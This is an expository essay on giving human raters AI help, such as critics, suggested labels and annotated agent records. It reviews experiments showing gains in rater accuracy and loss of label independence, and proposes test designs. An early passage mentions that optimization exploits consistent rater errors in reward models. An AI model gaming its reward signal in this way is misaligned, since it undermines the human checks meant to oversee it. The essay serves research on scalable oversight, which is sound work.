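# AI assistance for human raters and the loss of an independent check

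## What human labels are for, and why raters are given AI help

Companies and researchers who build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. These people are called raters (or labellers, annotators, assessors or contractors in some papers), and each judgment they record is a label, such as "answer B beats answer A", "this sentence is false" or "this program has a bug". As outputs have grown longer and more technical, raters have begun to miss a lot, and some developers now give them a second AI model to help. This is often a critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer.

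Raters with AI help tend to get more of the hard items right, but the mistakes they still make are often the AI's mistakes too. This is a problem if someone later uses their labels to measure how good the AI is. How serious the problem is depends on the purpose of the labels, which developers use for training, measurement and checking.

### Training, measurement and checking

The best-known use of human labels is training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors from a team of about 40 ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. They fitted it so that the difference between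 two answers' scores matched the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. A difference of 0 means a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a difference of 1 means a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model can score those answers by the million, so no person needs to look at each one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) classifies such models as reusable evaluators, unlike schemes in which people must supply a target for every new task. But a reward model also reproduces the raters' mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but consistent ones end up in the scores, and training then pushes the language model to exploit them. *LLM Critics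 Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, warns that strong optimization that exploits such systematic flaws could produce dangerous models.

Measurement means finding out how good a finished model is, or which of two is better. Ouyang and colleagues also used their contractors for this, counting how often they preferred the new model's answer to a baseline's. The prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training, and the comparison was repeated with raters who had produced no training labels. Such a comparison can still be reliable despite a fair amount of rater error, provided the errors favour neither model. AI help can make the errors favour one model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models score text from their own model family too highly, and an AI critic with that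 bias could pass it on to the rater.

Researchers use human labels to check automatic judges, which are models that score outputs in place of people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), for instance, a language model coded every response in the study, and an expert labelled a random sample of 320 to check the model's codes. A second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. Agreement was measured by kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. On one finely graded question, kappa was 0.52 between the model and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the question. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a similar routine in search evaluation, where trained assessors regularly supply labels to compare with a model's.

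In a check, the human label serves as the reference label, which researchers treat as correct when they score something else. Papers often call it "gold" or "ground truth", but these terms describe how the label is used and don't guarantee its quality. This use of human labels may well outlast the others. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, notes that even if AI raters produce all training labels, people may still have to train and evaluate those raters, "as is the case today".

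### Why careful labels are scarce

Some labels are cheap. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that assessors marked more than 86,000 documents as relevant or not for one round of TREC, a search-engine evaluation organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The work took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000, or about half a minute and 17 cents per document.

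McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to review model-written programs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and look things up. They took around 50 minutes per item, a pace at which the TREC job would have taken about 72,000 hours. They still caught far fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than AI critics did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge (of a particular software library, for example), and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Their critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

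Raters may do even worse at checking specialist facts in long documents. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to verify claims in AI-written research reports. The conditions were favorable. Each expert proposed research questions in areas where they had published, chose the reports they felt most comfortable with, and knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, including 120 real sentences with an error inserted on purpose. The experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Since about five in six of these claims were false, an expert who rejected everything would have scored better, and most of the mistakes must have been inserted errors that the experts missed.

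Using more raters would help somewhat. When Jain and colleagues had online workers fact-check single sentences from Google's Gemini, individual ratings were 75.1% accurate, and a majority vote over five or six ratings per sentence was 80.6% accurate. Their AI rater alone was 87.7% accurate. Majority votes are also hard to arrange for specialist material. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe that the best experts know one narrow area and cannot judge answers outside it. Huang and colleagues spent over 400 expert-hours on 944 claims and considered it impractical to assign several experts to each claim.

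*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) states a common complaint about leaving the job entirely to machines, which is that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. This is a reason to take a middle course, in which a person still gives the label and an AI assistant points out flaws or does part of the work. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this rater assistance.

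### Accuracy and independence

An assisted label is a judgment a rater gives after seeing an AI's critique, evidence, suggested label or score. An unassisted label is one the rater gives without having seen any AI output about the item, other than the output being judged. A rater who records a verdict, reads a critique and then revises the verdict has produced one of each.

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Two judges' errors are independent if, among items with the same true answer, knowing that one judge erred does not change the chance that the other did.

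If two judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the items. They disagree on 32%, and every disagreement exposes a mistake by one of them. If they always err together, both are wrong on 20% of the items and they never disagree, so comparing their labels reveals none of their mistakes. A high rate of agreement between a rater and an automatic judge may therefore mean that both are usually right, or only that they share their errors.

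Real cases fall between these extremes because some items are hard for everybody. The *DeepFact* experiment gives an unusually clear view of them, since the right answers were known. The experts first labelled the claims alone. They then saw an AI verifier's verdicts and reasons and, where a verdict differed from their label, decided which side had the better evidence. The table is based on Huang and colleagues' published breakdown of the 143 claims with known answers, counting each claim only as supported or unsupported.

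| | Experts alone | Experts after seeing the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels that are correct | 61% | 80% |
| Expert wrong, on the 104 claims the verifier got right | 38% | 8% |
| Expert wrong, on the 39 claims the verifier got wrong | 41% | 51% |
| Verifier's apparent accuracy, scored against the expert labels (true figure: 73%) | 56% | 81% |

Working alone, the experts erred about equally often whether or not the verifier had erred, so their errors were close to independent of the verifier's. This is only a rough test of the definition above, because the breakdown pools true and false claims. Afterwards the experts were much more accurate, and their remaining errors were mostly on claims the verifier also got wrong.

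The experts kept their answer on 19 of the 23 claims that they had right and the verifier had wrong. Most of the lost independence came from correct help, which removed the experts' errors wherever the verifier was right and left the errors that both had made. All 16 claims that both had wrong at the start stayed wrong. An assistant can therefore make a check less independent without misleading many people.

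The last row is the worrying one. The verifier looks worse than it is when scored against the unassisted labels, and better than it is when scored against the assisted labels. If the raters' unassisted accuracy is known and their errors are independent of the verifier's, one can calculate a correction for the underestimate. The size of the overestimate depends on how many errors the verifier shares with the assisted labels, which one can't determine from those labels alone.

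### From manual to automatic judging

Faggioli and colleagues arrange the possible divisions of labour along a range with four regions. They wrote about search, but the range also applies to other kinds of labels.

- Human judgment: people decide everything, perhaps with simple tools such as text highlighting.
- AI assistance: people judge with the help of, for example, machine-written summaries, or people and models each take the sub-tasks they do well.
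- Human verification: a model proposes a judgment with an explanation and a person accepts or rejects it, or a person picks the better of two machine judgments.
- Fully automated: no person takes part.

Rater assistance covers the two middle regions of the range, AI assistance and human verification. A critic that lists possible flaws and leaves the verdict to the rater is AI assistance. A tool that suggests a label for the rater to confirm is human verification. Routing, which Bridgers and colleagues call hybridization, assigns each item to either the AI or a human, usually according to the AI's confidence. It also sits in the middle of the range, although each individual label may be purely human or purely automatic.

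Assistance in this sense is deliberate, and someone records which labels were made with it. A rater who pastes the item into a chatbot without telling anyone also produces an assisted label, but nobody else knows which labels those are. Faggioli and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a set of judgments state how people and machines produced them.

TREC compared several levels of AI assistance in 2024. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports that some NIST assessors worked fully by hand, while others saw only passages that an automatic judge called UMBRELA had not discarded. In a third condition, assessors also saw UMBRELA's labels. UMBRELA also labelled everything by itself. The researchers then ranked the competing search systems by each set of labels and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau,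 which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

When systems were ranked topic by topic on a standard score for the top twenty results, the rankings from manual labels correlated with UMBRELA's at 0.55. The correlation was 0.62 with the filter and 0.72 when raters could see UMBRELA's labels. This suggests that seeing the labels pulled raters toward them, but does not prove it, because each condition used different topics and filtering may account for part of the rise. Over all topics together, the three correlations were nearly equal, between 0.87 and 0.89. The pull might therefore not matter to someone who only wants to rank systems, but it should matter to someone who wants to know whether UMBRELA is right about a particular passage.

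### Where the uses conflict

AI help can make a label better for training but worse as a check. The assisted labels in the *DeepFact* table look better for training, since a reward model fitted to labels that are 80% correct should usually beat one fitted to labels that are 61% correct. It may not always do so, because the errors that remain are more systematic, and optimization exploits systematic errors. When the same labels are used to check the verifier, they overstate its accuracy by eight points. When labels are used to compare systems, AI help can make them better or worse, depending on whether the critic is related to any of those systems.

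In Huang and colleagues' protocol, an AI verifier helps revise the reference labels, and the researchers then score it against the revised labels. They acknowledge that repeated revisions could make the labels reflect the verifiers' tendencies, so they plan a new expert audit whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. They also keep the hidden claims with known answers as a separate measure.

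The TREC data show how far a score can drift without an outside check. Dietz and colleagues used UMBRELA, an automatic judge, to re-sort the results of systems submitted in 2024, and then used it to grade them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when graded with human labels. Re-sorting did improve the results by the human standard, but UMBRELA's grades were misleading. This case involved no assisted raters, but the same paper lists a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people trust machine labels blindly, and human labels of that sort would have hidden the gap.

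Unassisted labels are only as good as the judgment of the people who make them. Faggioli and colleagues add that if human labels define what is correct, no experiment scored against them can show that a machine has surpassed human judgment. A developer may therefore have to choose between independent labels that are often wrong and AI-assisted labels that are mostly right but biased toward the model they are supposed to test.

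Researchers also have to decide early whether to give raters AI help, because a rater who has read the AI's critique of an item can no longer label that item unassisted. They can always show the AI's comments to an unassisted rater later. Researchers who need an independent check therefore keep AI output away from the raters from the start. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), for example, the human raters received exactly the same prompt as the AI judge and never saw its labels or one another's.

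## Measuring what critiques add to rater accuracy

If AI help makes labels less independent, it should make them more accurate in return, and a developer needs to know by how much. A rater who reads a list of possible flaws will usually report more flaws than one who reads nothing, and may do so even if half the list is wrong. So a developer can't tell from the number of flaws reported whether the rater was more careful or more gullible.

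### The first demonstration

In the first experiment to deal with this problem, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Each item had a passage of perhaps 1,500 to 3,000 words, a request to summarize one aspect of it (such as a story's setting), and an answer of up to a paragraph. Raters listed every flaw they could find and scored the answer from 1 to 7.

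Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, with those it rated most helpful at the top. Raters could click a critique to copy it into their own list and edit it there, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

The answers came from the model, a person summarizing honestly, and the same person writing a deliberately misleading summary with a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters judged each type of answer with and without help, making six conditions. For each question, six raters who had not seen the passage before took one condition each, so differences between passages can't explain the results.

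Raters who saw AI critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who didn't. On the model's own answers, they found something to criticize 78% of the time, against 54% for unassisted raters, and gave an average score of 4.9 rather than 5.6. The largest increase was in minor flaws found, but the number of serious ones rose too. Assisted raters copied about as many critiques as unassisted raters wrote in total. Since their overall count was only about 50% higher, they must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own. The AI critiques therefore partly replaced the raters' own search for flaws as well as adding to it.

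Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that raters might be accepting false critiques. The critic always produced critiques, even when an answer was perfect, so raters saw complaints about good summaries too. If raters believed whatever they read, we would expect them to list more flaws and give lower scores.

They answered the objection with planted flaws, which are errors inserted on purpose so that their presence is known without asking a rater. The people who had written the misleading summaries described the flaws they had hidden, then checked whether other raters' lists mentioned them. Unassisted raters found 27% of the hidden flaws and assisted raters found 45%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap is roughly two and a half times its own standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The same writers judged 73% of the critiques from unassisted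 raters to be valid, and 71% of those from assisted raters.

Raters therefore did not accept every critique. But a longer list with the same share of false critiques still contains more of them. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per answer, and dividing by the valid shares implies that false ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39. Each false critique may lead a rater to score an answer lower than it deserves. The test also used only summaries with a hidden flaw, so it doesn't measure how eight critiques would affect a rater's opinion of a flawless summary.

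### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues applied the method to harder material two years later. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained on contractors' ratings of critiques. To get planted flaws, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors could run a critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

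The researchers also used natural bugs, taken from programs that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. Both sets are somewhat unrepresentative. The inserted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch, and the contractors had chosen them partly because the critic had trouble catching them. A person had already caught every natural bug, which favors human reviewers.

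Assisted contractors began with a review that contained the critic's comments. They often deleted these comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own. Other contractors then compared reviews of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They scored whether each review mentioned the known bug, whether it left out anything serious, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

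Contractors who used the critic wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors alone, but no more thorough than the critic's own. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's, though more than those of unassisted contractors. This reduction matters because a critic can always become more thorough by listing more suspicions. McAleese and colleagues varied the length of the critic's lists to measure how many spurious claims came with each level of thoroughness. The assisted reviews achieved a better trade-off between thoroughness and spurious claims than the critic did at any setting.

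The experiment measured the reviews that raters wrote, not the labels they would give afterward. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and then to better models, but they did not train a model to test this. They mention that the assumption could fail if a critic removes some human biases but introduces new, consistent ones. The programs were also short, and none spanned several files.

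### Selection, detection and persuasion

The errors CriticGPT found in "flawless" training data are often the most striking evidence that assistance helps raters, but they are difficult to interpret. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters gave supposedly flawless answers such low ratings only 6% of the time.

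It would be a mistake to conclude that critiques make raters four times as good at finding errors. The 6% comes from flawless-rated answers in general, and the 24% only from answers the critic had flagged. Three things could contribute to the difference:

- Selection: the critic flagged answers that were worse to begin with, and a second rater would have marked many of them down anyway.
- Detection: the critique pointed out a real problem that the second rater would have missed.
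- Persuasion: the critique convinced the second rater of a problem that was imaginary or unimportant.

In an extreme case, selection alone could explain the result. Suppose the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that an unassisted second rater would have marked down. Unassisted raters would then have marked down 24% of the flagged answers (6 out of every 25), and reading the critiques would have contributed nothing. If the critic flagged half the answers, selection could account for at most 12%. No critic sorts answers this perfectly, so I would guess that reading the critiques had some effect, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages.

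A better experiment would use the comparisons in the table, with the same question to the rater in every group.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Flagged answers against randomly chosen ones, both re-rated without critiques | Selection |
| Flagged answers re-rated with critiques, against the same answers re-rated without | Detection and persuasion together |
| Sound answers re-rated with a false critique, against the same answers re-rated without | Persuasion |

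Specialists could separate the two parts of the second effect by judging whether each lower rating was justified, without knowing whether the rater had seen a critique.

If most of the 24% comes from selection, a developer could use the critic only to choose which answers get a second rating, and give those answers to raters who never see a critique. That would catch many of the same errors, and the second ratings would still be unassisted.

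### A randomized trial in law

The clearest recent evidence of a gain in accuracy comes from a court task. In the United States, a court can rule for the plaintiff by default if the defendant never responds, but it should first check that the plaintiff's papers are in order. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County for this check in debt cases. The assistant reads around 55 pages per case and, for each of seven legal requirements, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with an explanation and quotations from the file. Because it suggests labels rather than writing critiques, the results may not carry over exactly to critics.

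The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms, after the same 80 minutes of training. Both groups had the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Three research assistants had independently annotated each case, and their majority vote determined the reference label.

On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on a requirement and took 25.9% less time. The assistant nearly halved the errors, from about 12% of decisions to about 6%. The researchers express the accuracy gain as 6.0% relative to the unassisted group, which makes it sound small.

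Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall figures imply that, over 204 case reviews in each group, unassisted students rejected about 143 requirements that were satisfied, while assisted students rejected about 76. Assisted students caught about 75 of the 89 real defects, compared with about 67 for unassisted students. About three quarters of that difference came from a single requirement, on whether the plaintiff had asked for more money than the original complaint allowed. Counting only the defects found would have left out the main benefit.

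Worledge and colleagues also separated the decisions the assistant got right from those it got wrong. When it was wrong, assisted students still corrected most of its mistakes, but they were slightly less accurate than unassisted students, a pattern called over-reliance. Over-reliance affected few cases, and the gains from correct recommendations were larger. Assisted students were 1 to 3 points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences were not statistically significant.

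The comparison may understate the benefit to an actual court, where staff spend about four minutes on a case and the standard procedure has no such checklist. But the students used the assistant for only one session, and over-reliance could grow over weeks of use. The scoring could also have favored the assistant, because when a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, which would penalize slower reviewers whenever there was a defect. This can't explain most of the gain, however, since the unassisted students' errors were mainly wrongful rejections.

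### Where later experiments found less

Programmers gained much less in an experiment from the same year as CriticGPT. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs containing a total of 48 planted issues. The developers worked without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted issue and that they believed was machine-written.

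Developers found a median of 50% of the issues both without help and with GPT-4's review. That review already contained 42% of the issues on average, so the developers added little to it. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and looked mainly at the code it had commented on. Their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers without help. The extra issues they reported were mostly minor, and they saved no time. Developers given the complete review usually reported all of the planted issues, so they were willing to accept good help, but GPT-4's review had missed too many issues.

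Tufano and colleagues had a small sample. Their regression estimates that GPT-4's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding an issue, but the 95% interval runs from roughly halving the odds to roughly doubling them, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The contrast with CriticGPT makes sense even so, because CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors it helped, whereas GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt found slightly fewer issues than the developers did.

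Critics have improved since then. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether frontier models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The test had no human raters and didn't count false positives, so it shows which errors a critic could now point out to a rater, but not how much the rater's accuracy would improve.

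The best-known evidence on mathematical proofs is weaker than it first appears. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts, mostly former olympiad contestants, grade more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing the graders a list of possible gaps from OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. The graders said the lists made them considerably faster and better at finding errors. The researchers found no significant difference in how often the human grades agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and concluded that the lists had introduced no bias.

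I don't think the comparison can support that conclusion. The researchers did not assign the lists at random, and they were also revising the instructions and changing the mix of problems during the work. If o4-mini is usually right, graders should agree with it more often whether they become more accurate or begin to defer to it. An unchanged agreement rate therefore counts against the claimed improvement as much as against the suspected bias. The researchers did take the precaution of withholding the lists in experiments where a model judge selected proofs.

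Shared lists can also distort estimates of human error. Dekoninck and colleagues calculated that each grader is wrong about 5% of the time, based on two graders agreeing on 90.4% of the proofs both had seen. The calculation assumes independent errors. Where both graders had read the same list from o4-mini, they may have missed the same things, and the true error rate would then be higher.

Raters increasingly have to judge agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using a browser or writing and running code. The record of an agent's actions can be too long to read closely. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface that lists the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and links it to the relevant step. Twelve employees of a technology company used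 this interface and a plainer one to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong.

Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the plain one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident when they missed one, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64 with the plain one.

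The interface was unlikely to expose the agent's mistakes because the researchers wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark. A separate critic that checked the evidence independently might do better. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that 20 participants located errors in coding agents' records more accurately and quickly with a visual display than with raw logs. This suggests that layout alone can help, although the study covered only ten records and did not involve a critic.

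The largest recent experiment covers several of these settings. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as detecting deception and recognizing unsafe plans by agents. Raters worked alone, chose among up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, or reviewed a task that Google's Gemini had divided into parts and mostly filled in. Taking the most common answer of three raters on each item gave an accuracy of 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided task.

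Help with these tasks seems to make almost no difference overall because it raises accuracy when the model is right and lowers it when the model is wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and on those the candidates raised human accuracy by 7.3 points. On the rest, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Weighted by the number of items, the gain is worth 4.8 points and the loss 5.6, for a net change of −0.8. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational, so some of the change may come from differences between the groups. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on items where the AI had low confidence. Showing people two candidate answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The gain came mainly from adopting correct suggestions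 rather than overruling wrong ones.

More elaborate help is not necessarily better than simple help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two experiments in which people answered questions after consulting a model. Showing them opposing arguments, or having the model guide their research, gave no overall advantage over letting them talk to the model freely.

The following table compares the experiments that allow a count of flaws caught. Some of the figures are calculations from published averages.

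| Experiment | Form of help | Flaws caught, without and with help | False alarms, without and with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues: misleading summaries | Critiques | 27%, 45% | 0.23, 0.39 per answer |
| Tufano and colleagues: small programs | GPT-4 review | 50%, 50% (medians) | No direct count |
| Worledge and colleagues: debt cases | Suggested labels with quotations | 75%, 84% | 11%, 6% of satisfied requirements |
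| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: web agent's answers | Annotated record | 54%, 54% | 2 of 24, 0 of 24 |
| Shi and colleagues: unsafe agent plans | Candidate answers, or a divided task | 90%, 81% or 85% | Fewer with help |

The early finding that assistance helps raters catch more flaws still holds for some tasks, but not all. Raters seem to gain most when the assistant is better than they are at the task and gives them something they can check. In the last row, assistance made raters more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans. That is a worse result for raters whose job is to stop unsafe plans, even if overall accuracy goes up.

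### A minimum design for testing an assistant

Anyone who plans to assist raters can first test the assistant on their own kind of item. At a minimum, the test should randomly assign raters to work with or without the assistant, on the same items and with the same instructions and time limits. Jain and colleagues, for example, split their raters into ten separate groups, one without help and nine with different forms of it. Scoring the assistant by itself is also worthwhile, because it takes little extra effort and shows whether the raters add anything. Labels from the same rater tend to be similar, so the analysis should account for the number of raters and not treat every label as a separate observation.

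The test items need answers that are known independently of the assistant. The easiest way to get them is to plant flaws, preferably alongside some natural errors that specialists have confirmed. The choice of flaws can decide the result, because bugs that the critic tends to miss make it look worse, and bugs that people have already caught make the unassisted raters look better. Some of the flaws should be omissions, because current critics do so badly on them. The test also needs plenty of sound items, which can often be the original versions of the items with planted flaws.

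A test needs sound items to measure how often raters wrongly reject them. Suppose unassisted raters catch 50% of flaws and wrongly reject 10% of sound items, while assisted raters catch 60% and wrongly reject 20%. If half the items are flawed, both groups are 70% accurate. If only one item in ten is flawed, accuracy falls from 86% without help to 78% with it. An assistant that doesn't change accuracy in a test with many planted flaws can therefore reduce it in ordinary work if flaws are rarer there, so a test should report the rates of caught flaws and wrong rejections as well as overall accuracy.

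Finally, the results should be split by whether the assistant was right, and this determines how large the test must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Shi and colleagues, from 37% to 21%, at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 120 labels on different items that the assistant gets wrong. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, that would mean about 1,200 randomly chosen items, and more if each rater labels many of them. The test needs fewer labels if the assistant is first run on a large pool of items with known answers and most of its mistakes are included. The two sets of results should then be weighted by how often the assistant is right and wrong in the pool.

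## Measuring how far raters' labels move toward the machine's

Many developers have no items with known answers, but they can still measure how far an assistant moves their raters. Some raters label the items with the assistant's suggestions and others label them without, and the developer compares both sets of labels with the assistant's own. If the raters who saw the suggestions match the assistant much more often, the suggestions moved them. The developer can't tell from this whether the labels became more accurate. But any movement toward the assistant is a problem when the labels are meant as a check on it, because it raises the assistant's score whether or not its answers are right.

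Measuring how far the AI moves raters' labels requires a comparison with raters who worked without it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* that experts extracting details of events from news stories adopted the AI's version 60% of the time and spent 25% less time on the job. The experts would have picked out many of the same details by themselves, so the 60% doesn't measure the AI's influence.

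### Suggested tags for conversation quotes

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured most directly how far raters' labels move toward the machine's. They mainly used 200 quotes from group conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York City. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 tags, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal", and online workers picked every tag that fitted a quote, or none. Five people labelled each quote in each version of the task.

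In one version of the experiment, raters worked alone. In the others, they saw the tags GPT-4 had picked, either as a line of text below the quote, as the same line with a note that the tags came from an AI, or as answers already highlighted in the form. The experiment involved 410 raters, including those in repeats with a second model and a second set of conversations, and each rater saw only one version.

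The table gives the share of GPT-4's tags that the raters also picked. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| Raters who picked the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous support was highest, at 38%, when the tags were already highlighted. The note about AI can't have mattered much, since the majority figures for all three formats were within six points of each other.

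The table also limits how often a single rater could have picked GPT-4's tags. The average number of raters who picked a tag equals the sum of the shares picked by at least one, two, three, four and five of them. The first two shares are missing, but they can't be lower than the third or higher than 100%. So the average rater picked GPT-4's tags between 30% and 54% of the time when working alone, and between 65% and 78% of the time after seeing them. The majority vote moved further because the suggestions pushed everyone in the same direction, and majority voting strengthens a shared influence even though it reduces random errors. For example, if each rater's chance of picking a tag rises from 45% to 75%, and they otherwise decide independently, the chance of a majority rises from 41% to 90%.

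Schroeder and colleagues then used these labels to score the model, as a developer would. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and suits tags that apply to few items. For each tag, F1 is twice the number of quotes that both the model and the raters tagged, divided by the number the model tagged plus the number the raters tagged. Suppose GPT-4 puts a tag on 20 quotes and the raters put it on 10, with 7 in common. F1 is then 14/30, or 0.47. If the raters see GPT-4's choices and tag 18 quotes, 15 of which GPT-4 also tagged, F1 rises to 30/38, or 0.79.

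I made up the counts, but the two scores are the real averages over the 20 tags. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions as text, although its tags were the same in both calculations. Llama 3.1, the second model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels it had influenced.

The change varied by tag. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 on a tag about trust in community organizations, but stayed at 0.81 on discussions of the post-pandemic future, where raters and model had agreed from the start. The suggestions also changed how common different motives seemed in the conversations. Majorities of unassisted raters found 4 quotes in which people based their vaccine decision on data, which made it clearly the rarest of three personal motives. Majorities of assisted raters found 19, as many as they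 found for getting back to normal.

Assisting raters with one company's model and testing another's would help less than a developer might expect. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted raters, so labels influenced by GPT-4 would probably inflate Llama's score as well.

The experiment shows that the raters' labels moved a long way and that this raised GPT-4's score, but it doesn't show that the raters became less accurate. The task is subjective, a quote can reasonably carry several tags, and raters in a pilot agreed with one another only to a low or moderate degree. A second panel of unassisted raters would also have scored well below 1 against the first, so 0.47 isn't a measure of GPT-4's accuracy. The suggestions may have helped raters by reminding them of tags they had overlooked in a long list. Or GPT-4 may have used some tags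 in a different sense from the raters, who then adopted that sense.

GPT-4's suggested tags did not make raters noticeably more careless. Raters failed 11.6% of the test questions, which had answers that nearly everyone in the pilot agreed on, and the rate didn't differ significantly with suggestions. They reported more confidence in their work when they had the tags. They also took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds alone, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the tags were. Schroeder and colleagues caution that online workers may be unusually easy to influence and that specialists might resist more.

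### Professional assessors at TREC

The TREC 2024 comparison gives some evidence about professional assessors. Upadhyay and colleagues found that assessors' topic-by-topic rankings of search systems moved closer to those of the automatic judge UMBRELA as they got more help from it. The correlation was 0.553 with no help, 0.616 with UMBRELA's filter, and 0.718 when assessors also saw its labels.

Filtering alone forces some agreement, because an assessor can't mark a passage relevant if she never sees it. Both assisted conditions had the filter, so the increase from 0.616 to 0.718 better estimates the effect of seeing the labels. Other ways of scoring the systems give smaller increases. With a score that covers the top hundred results, for example, the three correlations are 0.767, 0.783 and 0.829.

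Each condition had its own 27 to 30 topics, which the assessors chose themselves, so the topics could explain some of the differences between conditions. Upadhyay and colleagues recalculated the averages on random subsets of topics, and the spread of the results suggests the gap between 0.553 and 0.718 is about two standard errors. The gap between 0.553 and 0.616 could easily be due to chance.

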